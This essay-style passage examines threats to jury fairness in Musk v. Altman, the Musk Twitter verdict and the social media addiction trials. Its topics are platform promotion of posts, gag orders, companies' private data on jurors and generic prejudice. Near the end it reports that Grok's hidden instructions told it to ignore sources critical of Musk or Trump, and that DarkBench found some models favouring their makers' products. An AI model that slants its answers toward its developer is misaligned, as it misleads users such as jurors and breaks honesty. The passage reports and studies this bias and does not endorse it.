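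In March the jury found that Musk had defrauded the shareholders. His lawyers then claimed that the verdict form showed bias, because the jurors had written one figure, $4.20, in blue ink and the other numbers in black. The number 420 is slang for cannabis, and it also appeared in Musk's 2018 announcement that he might take Tesla private at $420 a share and in his offer of $54.20 a share for Twitter. In a letter to Breyer, his lawyers called the joke "bizarre and highly questionable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Takes a Swipe at Bowtied Judge in Twitter Investor Case* (2026). Musk posted a picture of the judge in a red bow tie and put his chance of a fair trial at "0.0%".

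The blue ink is weak evidence, because jurors could have reached the figure honestly, noticed the coincidence and marked it. But losing parties have little other evidence, because Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops them from using jurors' accounts of their deliberations to attack a verdict, with narrow exceptions such as outside information that reached the jury. In *Warger v. Shauers* (2014), the Supreme Court applied the ban even to a party who wanted to prove that a juror had lied during voir dire. After a verdict, a party can therefore rarely use what a juror said in the jury room to show that the juror's promise to be fair was false.

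Breyer mostly upheld the verdict, so Musk did not get a new trial over the ink. In August 2026 Musk gave notice that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to Mealey's *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026).

The verdicts also do not closely match Musk's unpopularity. In 2023 a jury in the same San Francisco court cleared him of fraud over the 2018 Tesla post, after the judge refused to move the trial to Texas. His political work came later, so the jurors in 2026 may have been more hostile, but the investors' cases also rested on different facts.

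### What Musk posted and what X promoted

During jury selection in Oakland, Musk posted about the case on X more than 20 times. "Scam Altman and Greg Stockman stole a charity. Full stop," he wrote. He also claimed that a win for OpenAI would permanently undermine charitable giving in the United States. OpenAI also used X to call the suit "a baseless and jealous bid to derail a competitor" in an exchange reported in MLex's *Musk, OpenAI engage in social media feud* (2026).

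Musk also seems to have promoted a post by the reporter Ronan Farrow about his long *New Yorker* investigation of Altman. Farrow had posted it on April 6. Three weeks later, on the day of jury selection, it was turning up in many users' feeds, and Bloomberg Law's reporters wrote that Musk "appeared to amplify" it. *Elon Musk posted more than two dozen times on X attacking OpenAI* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, adds that X had labeled the post as "boosted" by his account. The newsletter is a weak source, but the label would explain why the reporters connected the post with Musk. Neither source reports how many people saw the post or where they lived.

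A boosted or promoted post reaches people differently from the posts about Mangione. Engagement ranking places posts by users' predicted reactions, and authors cannot request a higher position. Someone who promotes a post asks the platform to insert it into the feeds of people who may not follow the account, usually for money and with a label, and can often choose the audience by location. Predictions still play a part. According to X's *What are Promoted Ads?*, users see a promoted post only if it is likely to interest them, based on signals such as the accounts they follow and what they repost.

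In the invented feed from the Mangione section, the court report scored 0.14 and came last. If the newspaper paid to promote it, Ana might see it near the top, although she would be no more likely to react to it. Its reach would then depend largely on the budget, and less on how Ana and people like her behave.

Any litigant with money can pay for promotion. At an illustrative price of $6 per thousand views, a million views would cost $6,000, which is trivial in a $150 billion lawsuit. OpenAI could have tried to promote an article critical of Musk in the same way, but on X it would have needed approval from a company Musk controlled.

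A platform's owner can also change the ranking itself, which is more troubling. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one post drew fewer views than he wanted. Such a change needs no label, so opposing lawyers might never learn of it. There is no evidence that X changed its ranking for the Oakland trial, and the Farrow post seems to have been promoted visibly.

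Whether any of it reached a juror is unknown, but it could easily have. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about a fifth of American adults use X. At that rate, the chance that at least one of nine randomly chosen jurors used it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. The jury sat from 8:30 to 1:40, Monday to Thursday, so jurors spent about 147 hours a week outside the courtroom.

An article critical of Altman mattered because he was going to testify, and a juror who read it would have seen an attack on his character that his lawyers had no chance to answer. Two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, covered some of the same material when they testified about the board's decision to fire Altman in 2023, so the article may have added little to what jurors learned from sworn witnesses.

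### Data that only the parties hold

Gonzalez Rogers let both sides read jurors' public posts but forbade them to ask for access to anything private, following the bar association opinion described in the Boston section. She added her own requirement that any lawyer who asked a potential juror about something found online tell that person about the search.

Such rules are written for lawyers who look at a profile from outside. X has records of what its users watched, liked and wrote in private, and can see them without sending a request. OpenAI was in a similar position, since one potential juror said he now used ChatGPT instead of Google. Nothing suggests that either company looked at jurors' records. A judge in a case like this could still explicitly order the parties not to search their systems for information about jurors, which would burden no one.

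The order also banned any contact with seated jurors "in person or by any other means". A post promoted nationwide would hardly count as contact with a juror, but one that a party targeted at seven counties during the trial would come much closer. The order does not mention such targeting.

A juror in this trial who broke the rule against research might also have got the answer from a party's own product. OpenAI, a defendant, makes ChatGPT, and the plaintiff's company makes Grok, the chatbot on X. If a juror had asked either chatbot whether OpenAI had stolen a charity, the opposing side would have had good reason to object, even if the answer was accurate.

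### Gag orders on lawyers and on parties

On April 28, before the jurors came in for opening statements, OpenAI's lawyers complained about Musk's posts. Gonzalez Rogers asked Musk how the trial could make progress if he kept "making things worse outside the courtroom". The Washington Examiner's *Judge excoriates Musk for posting about OpenAI case and threatens gag order* (2026) reported that she raised the possibility of a gag order but said she was reluctant to issue one. According to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026), Musk answered that he had only responded after OpenAI "posted very publicly about this case". Musk, Altman and Brockman all agreed to keep their posts to a minimum.

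The law gives judges more control over lawyers than over their clients. The leading case, *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991), began when a grand jury indicted the owner of a Las Vegas vault company from which police drugs and money had disappeared. Within hours his lawyer, Dominic Gentile, told a press conference that the client was innocent and that a police detective was more likely to be the thief. Six months later a jury acquitted the client. Nobody in the jury pool remembered the press conference, but the state bar still reprimanded Gentile.

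The Supreme Court divided five to four on two questions, with Justice Sandra Day O'Connor in the majority on both. It held that a state may discipline a lawyer for statements with a "substantial likelihood of materially prejudicing" a case, which is easier to prove than the clear and present danger required against the press. The majority reasoned that lawyers learn confidential information through their work and that the public treats what they say as authoritative. But the Court also threw out Gentile's reprimand, because Nevada's rule had seemed to permit a general description of the defence and was too vague for him to know where that permission ended.

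The professional rule in most states, based on the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.6, uses the same standard. An exception lets a lawyer reply to recent publicity that neither lawyer nor client started, but only as far as needed to protect the client. Musk's excuse resembles this exception, although the rule does not bind a party who is not a lawyer. His posts would have fit the exception poorly, because more than 20 is a lot for a reply to OpenAI's statement, and boosting an article from three weeks earlier does not answer that statement.

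Appeal courts disagree about how much danger a judge must show before silencing a party. In *In re Murphy-Brown* (2018), which arose from civil suits by neighbours of hog farms, the Fourth Circuit struck down a gag order on the parties, lawyers and potential witnesses. It applied the strictest constitutional test and faulted the trial judge for not first considering measures such as voir dire. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the Oakland court, had set a similar test for an order against lawyers in *Levine v. U.S. District Court* (1985). Under that test, a judge may restrict speech only if it poses a serious and imminent threat to the trial, the order is no wider than necessary, and no less restrictive alternative is available.

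A mutual promise is a less restrictive alternative to a court order, so the judge was on sound legal ground in asking for one first. If the promise had failed, she would have had a much stronger record to support an order. Asking both sides for a promise also spared her an argument about which side had started it. The parties had an unusual reason to keep their word, since they gave it to the person who would decide the case.

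An order might not have worked much better. The nearest precedent is Donald Trump's 2024 criminal trial in New York. Trump also had a platform, as majority owner of the company that runs Truth Social. Judge Juan Merchan forbade him to attack witnesses and jurors, then fined him $1,000 for each of ten violations, most of them posts on Truth Social. Merchan acknowledged that $1,000, the legal maximum, was too little to deter a rich defendant, and warned Trump that he could be jailed. Federal judges can impose larger fines, but few would be large enough to deter Musk.

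A standard gag order would also not have covered the boost. It forbids a party to make statements about the case, and Musk could have argued that Farrow's words were not his statement. An order that covers a party who owns a platform would have to forbid that party to promote anyone's posts about the trial or change how the platform ranks them.

### Whether the promise held

The promise to keep posts to a minimum was so vague that only another burst would plainly have broken it. Accounts of the end of the trial mention neither a gag order nor a second clash over social media. This is some evidence that Musk held back enough to satisfy the judge, since Savitt's team had complained within a day of the first burst and had good reason to do so again. Altman testified that Musk continued "to publicly attack us", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026),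 but he did not say when. A daily count of the parties' posts about the case, before and after April 28, would be a better test. It should include promoted posts, which would not appear on Musk's own page if he had neither written nor reposted them.

Once the case was over Musk returned to the subject at once, and by then there was no jury left to protect.

### A verdict about dates

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18, and at 10:23 Judge Gonzalez Rogers announced that they had a verdict. All nine agreed that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their finding and dismissed his claims. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

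The jurors could have reached this result because the evidence on the dates was clear, or because they strongly disliked Musk and the time limit was the quickest way to rule against him. The verdict form cannot settle which, because the jurors answered only the questions about time, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported. When Musk learned of OpenAI's plans is a fairly narrow question that emails and documents can answer, and it probably leaves less room for personal feeling than the question of who betrayed whom. The judge's agreement is a modest check on the jury, but she had said all along that she would accept its verdict, and "substantial evidence" means only that the jurors could reasonably decide as they did.

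The posts and the boosted article were hostile to the side that won. Perhaps no juror saw them, or some did and were unmoved, or the material made Musk look worse.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, complaining that the judge and jury had decided the case on a "calendar technicality" and never reached the merits. Unlike his complaint about the Twitter verdict, this one does not depend on the jurors' feelings about him. OpenAI won, so it has no reason to ask a court who saw the Farrow post, and X owns the records that could show this.

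## The social media addiction trials: jurors who use the product on trial

In 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers and a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had to choose juries for trials over whether social media harms children. They could expect most candidates to use the defendants' apps or have children who did, whereas in *Musk v. Altman* Gonzalez Rogers could hope to find jurors with no strong feelings about either man. The alleged defect was the feed itself, so the jurors would be judging the software that chose what they saw.

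### Design claims and their results

Thousands of plaintiffs, including young people, school districts and states, have sued Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok and Snap (which makes Snapchat). They claim the companies built features such as endless scrolling to keep children on the apps, and that these features caused depression, eating disorders and other harm. The companies deny the claims.

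The plaintiffs attack the design because a federal law, Section 230, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues explain the distinction between design and posts in a 2026 primer for judges by comparing a feed to a grocery store. Food companies make the products, but the store decides what to put at eye level. A ranked feed is like a store that rearranges its shelves for each customer. An endowment of the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, funded the primer. The companies reply that the Constitution protects their arrangement of posts as speech.

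Jurors may find the distinction hard to keep in mind. A juror whose niece saw cruel videos on Instagram has a complaint about content, which the law mostly excludes. Before a federal trial planned for June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said she would remind jurors daily that they could not hold the companies liable for posts, according to Daily Journal's *Judge to instruct jury daily on content limits*.

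That trial never took place, because the companies settled, and most of the other cases have ended the same way.

| Case | What the jury did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta | Imposed $375 million in penalties on March 24 | A judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million more in August; Meta is appealing |
| K.G.M., a young woman, against Meta and Google (Los Angeles) | Found both companies liable on March 25, in a $6 million verdict | Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June; Meta appealed in July |
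| Kentucky school district against four companies (federal) | No jury sat | The companies settled in May for $27 million |
| Four states against Meta (federal) | Heard about a week of the trial in August | Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion |
| S.J. and K.D.B., two teenagers, against Meta and Snap (Los Angeles) | No jury sat | Meta and then Snap settled during jury selection |

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, an early trial chosen from many similar lawsuits to show how juries respond. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports the ruling that upheld the verdict. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the states' trial ran from August 18 to August 26, ending before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could testify.

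The settlements don't necessarily show that the companies feared jurors. The jury in the states' case was only advisory, as in *Musk v. Altman*, so Meta had more reason to worry about the judge. Snap had also settled with K.G.M. a week before her trial was due to start. After the November settlement, the plaintiffs' lawyer Mark Lanier told CBS News, "We believe this jury would have found the companies' conduct reprehensible," but the court was still choosing that jury, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

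### Questioning people who use the apps

Choosing K.G.M.'s twelve jurors and six alternates took six days. Meta's lawyers tried to remove people hostile to Facebook and Instagram, according to eNCA's *Opinions of Zuckerberg hang over social media addiction trial jury selection*. K.G.M.'s lawyers tried to remove people, mostly men, who blamed parents for children's troubles online. Many candidates brought up Zuckerberg. One young woman said she felt impartial towards the plaintiff, but the defendant "would start further behind" because of things Zuckerberg had done. Lanier removed a man who liked Zuckerberg and regretted not owning Meta shares.

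Luis Li, a lawyer for YouTube, asked the panel whether people spend too much time on their phones, and most nodded. When he asked whether this was a problem for society, most raised their hands. When he asked whether it was "because of YouTube", people hesitated. They shared a belief about phones in general but had not decided who was to blame, and YouTube needed them to keep that belief separate from the question of blame. The jury eventually found against both YouTube and Meta.

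In federal court, Gonzalez Rogers limited lawyers' questions much more tightly. While planning the school district's trial in April, she allowed each side 15 minutes of questions and said that she did not aim to disqualify everyone with feelings about social media. When the defence wanted to ask candidates only about negative feelings, she told the lawyers to ask about positive ones too, according to Daily Journal's *Court considers recording Zuckerberg testimony for future MDL cases* (2026). She disliked the plaintiffs' proposal to ask whether social media addiction is real because the question did not allow for a conversation.

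She used a similar approach in August for the states' case against Meta. She asked potential jurors about their own social media use, their knowledge of Meta's other lawsuits and any strong feelings about such companies (Ortutay, 2026, *Jury selection begins in Meta youth harms trial in California federal court*). One person compared the effect of "doomscrolling" to that of cocaine (Malay Mail, 2026). After nearly six hours, she seated five women and three men.

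During those six hours, no prospective juror would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*. This is weaker evidence of bias against Meta than it looks. "Safe" is a high standard, and many people who let their children ride bicycles would hesitate to call cycling safe. The prospective jurors were also answering in front of strangers, where it would take some nerve to praise Instagram's effect on children.

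The answer could even have helped Meta rebut the states' claim that it had misled the public about the dangers of its apps. A defence lawyer could have asked how Meta had fooled a public that unanimously distrusts Instagram. The states would have replied that people learned of the dangers from leaked documents and earlier lawsuits, years after many of their children had joined.

### Generic prejudice

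Psychologists distinguish generic prejudice, which is bias against a kind of defendant or product, from specific prejudice, which concerns the facts of one case. A potential juror who was convinced that Instagram ruins teenage girls would have a generic prejudice even if they had never heard of K.G.M., while one who had read a leaked medical report about her might have a specific prejudice. Neil Vidmar studied generic prejudice in Canadian sexual abuse trials, where about a third of the potential jurors said under oath that they could not be impartial because of the nature of the charge.

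Most of the usual safeguards do little against generic prejudice. Moving the trial does not help if people in the next county use the same apps and hold the same opinions, and delaying it does not help if those opinions come from daily life. Jurors who follow instructions to avoid news of the case keep the bias they arrived with. Even the question that Judge O'Toole refused to ask in Boston, about what facts people had learned, would not reveal this bias. The results of Salerno and her colleagues suggest that lawyers have to ask specific questions about attitudes.

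Corporate defendants argue that these attitudes now threaten a fair trial. In Law360's *Mitigating The Risk Of Antiestablishment Jurors*, consultants at the firm Persuasion Strategies warn that the social media cases show the risks of jurors who are biased against corporations and prone to conspiratorial thinking. The consultants advise defence lawyers, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. Meta's lawyer Phyllis Jones asked more modestly that both sides "start fairly".

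Plaintiffs can answer that common experience is not bias. Judges routinely tell jurors to use their common sense, and they don't disqualify drivers from car crash trials. A person who has tried and failed to put down a phone may understand testimony about endless scrolling better than someone who has never owned one. Excluding everyone with that experience would also raise Carrelli's problem of an unrepresentative jury.

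Both sides have a point, because a juror's experience can either help them understand the evidence or take its place. A juror who says "I know how that feels" is using experience as the law intends, but one who says "my niece went the same way, so it must have been Instagram" has decided what caused the harm without listening to the experts. It would be useful to ask candidates what evidence could persuade them that the app did not cause the harm. The young woman who thought Meta would start further behind might have had a good answer, and the man who regretted not owning shares might not.

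Experiments offer some support for the defence's worry. In two mock jury experiments published in 1996, the psychologist Robert MacCoun found that people treated a company more harshly than a wealthy individual who had done the same thing, so wealth alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But Valerie Hans, who interviewed jurors from real cases for *Business on Trial* (2000), found that many were more suspicious of the people suing than of the businesses, and that jurors' general opinions about business were only weakly related to their decisions. No experiment appears to have tested whether attitudes to social media or AI companies change verdicts.

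The verdict for K.G.M. is hard to interpret for the same reason. Her $6 million award equals about 15 minutes of revenue for Meta, which took in $201 billion in 2025. The award's modest size does not show that the jurors decided fairly who was responsible, even though a jury that only wanted to punish Zuckerberg could have asked for far more.

### Whether jurors could keep scrolling

Kuhl told the jurors not to change how they used Facebook, Instagram or YouTube during the trial, which was expected to last eight weeks. She did not ask them to stop using the platforms, but they were not to open new accounts or change their settings, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Landmark trial accusing tech giants of harming children with addictive social media*.

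The first half of this is the ordinary rule. California Courts guidance lets jurors use social media for matters unrelated to the case unless a judge orders otherwise. The second half is unusual, and is probably meant to prevent private experiments. For example, a juror who had heard testimony about Instagram's settings for teenagers might open a teenager's account to try them.

The instruction could not stop jurors from noticing how the apps worked on them. Jurors in a trial over a faulty machine don't go home and use it, but a juror who opened YouTube after a day of testimony about autoplay would be examining the product, whether or not they meant to. A ban would not have been neutral either, because a juror who found it painful to stay off Instagram for eight weeks would have had personal evidence for the plaintiff. Kuhl's rule leaves jurors' habits as they were, which is probably the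 least bad choice.

### What the companies know about jurors

As in *Musk v. Altman*, the companies held private data about jurors who used their products. Judges have treated this as a real danger, although there is no documented case of a company using such data to choose a jury.

The clearest reasoning comes from a patent case in Boston. In January 2024, federal judge Dennis Saylor's *Order on Use of Juror Information* forbade Google to look at its own data about anyone in the jury pool. He thought it "almost certain" that many or all of them used Google's products. Google's lawyers had promised not to look, but he considered the possible invasion of privacy serious enough to need an order. He also barred both sides from researching potential jurors online until the jury was sworn in. After that, Google's lawyers could use its search engine only as any member of the public could.

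Kuhl went further, approving an order in January 2026 that kept jurors' names from both sides and banned all research on jurors, including by facial recognition. She had first proposed to let the lawyers know the names but not tell their clients, according to ABA Journal's *Jurors will remain anonymous in first social media addiction trial*. Daily Journal's *Snap exits first teen trial while key rulings steer social media litigation* (2026) explains that she wanted to put the parties "on an even footing", since the companies had large amounts of data and the means to analyse it. The defence had suggested a narrower rule that would let both sides use public sources.

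In the school district's case, Gonzalez Rogers banned the companies from using their internal data to research the jury pool, an issue her order in *Musk v. Altman* had not addressed. The plaintiffs requested the ban, and the companies did not contest it and promised not to consult the data (Atkins, 2026, *Meta, Others Can't Look At Internal Data To Probe Jury Pool*).

Unlike a ban on internal data, which has no drawback for the court, Kuhl's wider ban would have kept the defence in the Boston bombing case from finding the two jurors' posts. The narrower rule that the companies proposed would have allowed such searches while protecting private data, and it seems the better model.

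A court would not easily discover a breach. A company's logs should record which employees accessed an account, but the company keeps those logs. A judge could require a sworn statement from the person who manages access to the logs, or have an outside examiner compare the logs with the jury list after the trial.

### Feeds and advertisements

Control over ranking would also let a company push down posts about its own trial or show more stories about its safety tools. Nobody has shown that Meta or Google did this during any of these trials, and the risk to a jury remains hypothetical.

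In September 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had run a test in three American cities in which its News Feed showed people favourable stories about the company, some of them written by Facebook. Facebook replied that it had labelled the items and had not changed its ranking. The test did not involve a trial, but a company with this ability could run a similar one in the county from which a court draws its jurors. A judge could order a defendant to keep a record of any change that affects posts about the company, and to treat the trial county like the rest of the country.

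Companies without social media feeds have also tried to win favor with potential jurors. Samsung, a frequent defendant in patent trials in the small town of Marshall, Texas, sponsored an ice rink near the courthouses there. Since 2024, Meta has widely advertised Instagram's Teen Accounts, which put extra restrictions on younger users. A parent called for jury service could easily have seen these ads, though there is no evidence that Meta aimed them at particular courts.

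Advertising to potential jurors would be cheap. Los Angeles County has about 7.5 million adults, and showing each of them an advertisement ten times would cost $450,000 at the price assumed for *Musk v. Altman*, $6 per thousand views. Meta would pay nobody to run the advertisement on its own apps, and would lose only what other advertisers would have paid for the space. The advertisement need not mention the trial, so, like Musk's boosted post, it would fall outside an ordinary gag order. Lawyers could still ask potential jurors whether they remembered seeing advertisements about Instagram's safety, but neither judge is reported to have asked that.

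### A chatbot made by the defendant

Meta has built its chatbot, Meta AI, into Instagram and Facebook, and Google makes Gemini and puts AI summaries in its search results. As in *Musk v. Altman*, a juror who broke the rule against research could therefore have got an answer from a party's own product.

There is some evidence that chatbots can favour their makers. In February 2025 users found that Grok's hidden instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk's company xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran and colleagues tested models from five companies with prompts that included requests to compare chatbots, and some models favoured their own developer's products.

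Nobody appears to have tested what chatbots say about pending cases against their makers, so whether they would mislead a juror is unknown. The way they compare products may not show this, because describing a lawsuit is a different task. A researcher could easily test it by asking several chatbots the same questions about the case against Meta on several days, then having lawyers mark the errors and omissions without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. If Meta AI left out the plaintiffs' evidence more often than the others did, that would be a reason for the judge to name it in the jury instruction.

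### Attitudes to AI, and suits over chatbots

Chatbot makers may be the next companies to face this kind of jury, and Americans are wary of AI. In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

If 64% of potential jurors thought AI was moving too fast, and a court drew twelve of them at random, about one jury in three would include at least nine people who thought so, enough for a verdict in a California civil trial. But the polls were about AI in general, and somebody who wants slower progress may still doubt that a chatbot caused a particular death. Li's questions to the Los Angeles panel showed a similar difference between worrying about phones and blaming YouTube.

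As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided a lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. The best-known case that might have reached a jury was brought by Megan Garcia of Florida against Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented personalities. The court set a trial for November 2026, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT's part in his suicide.

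Jurors in a chatbot case may have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and some will be fond of it. Lawyers for the social media companies mostly had to look for jurors who were hostile to their clients, but lawyers for a bereaved family in a chatbot case may have as much reason to ask whether jurors are attached to the product.
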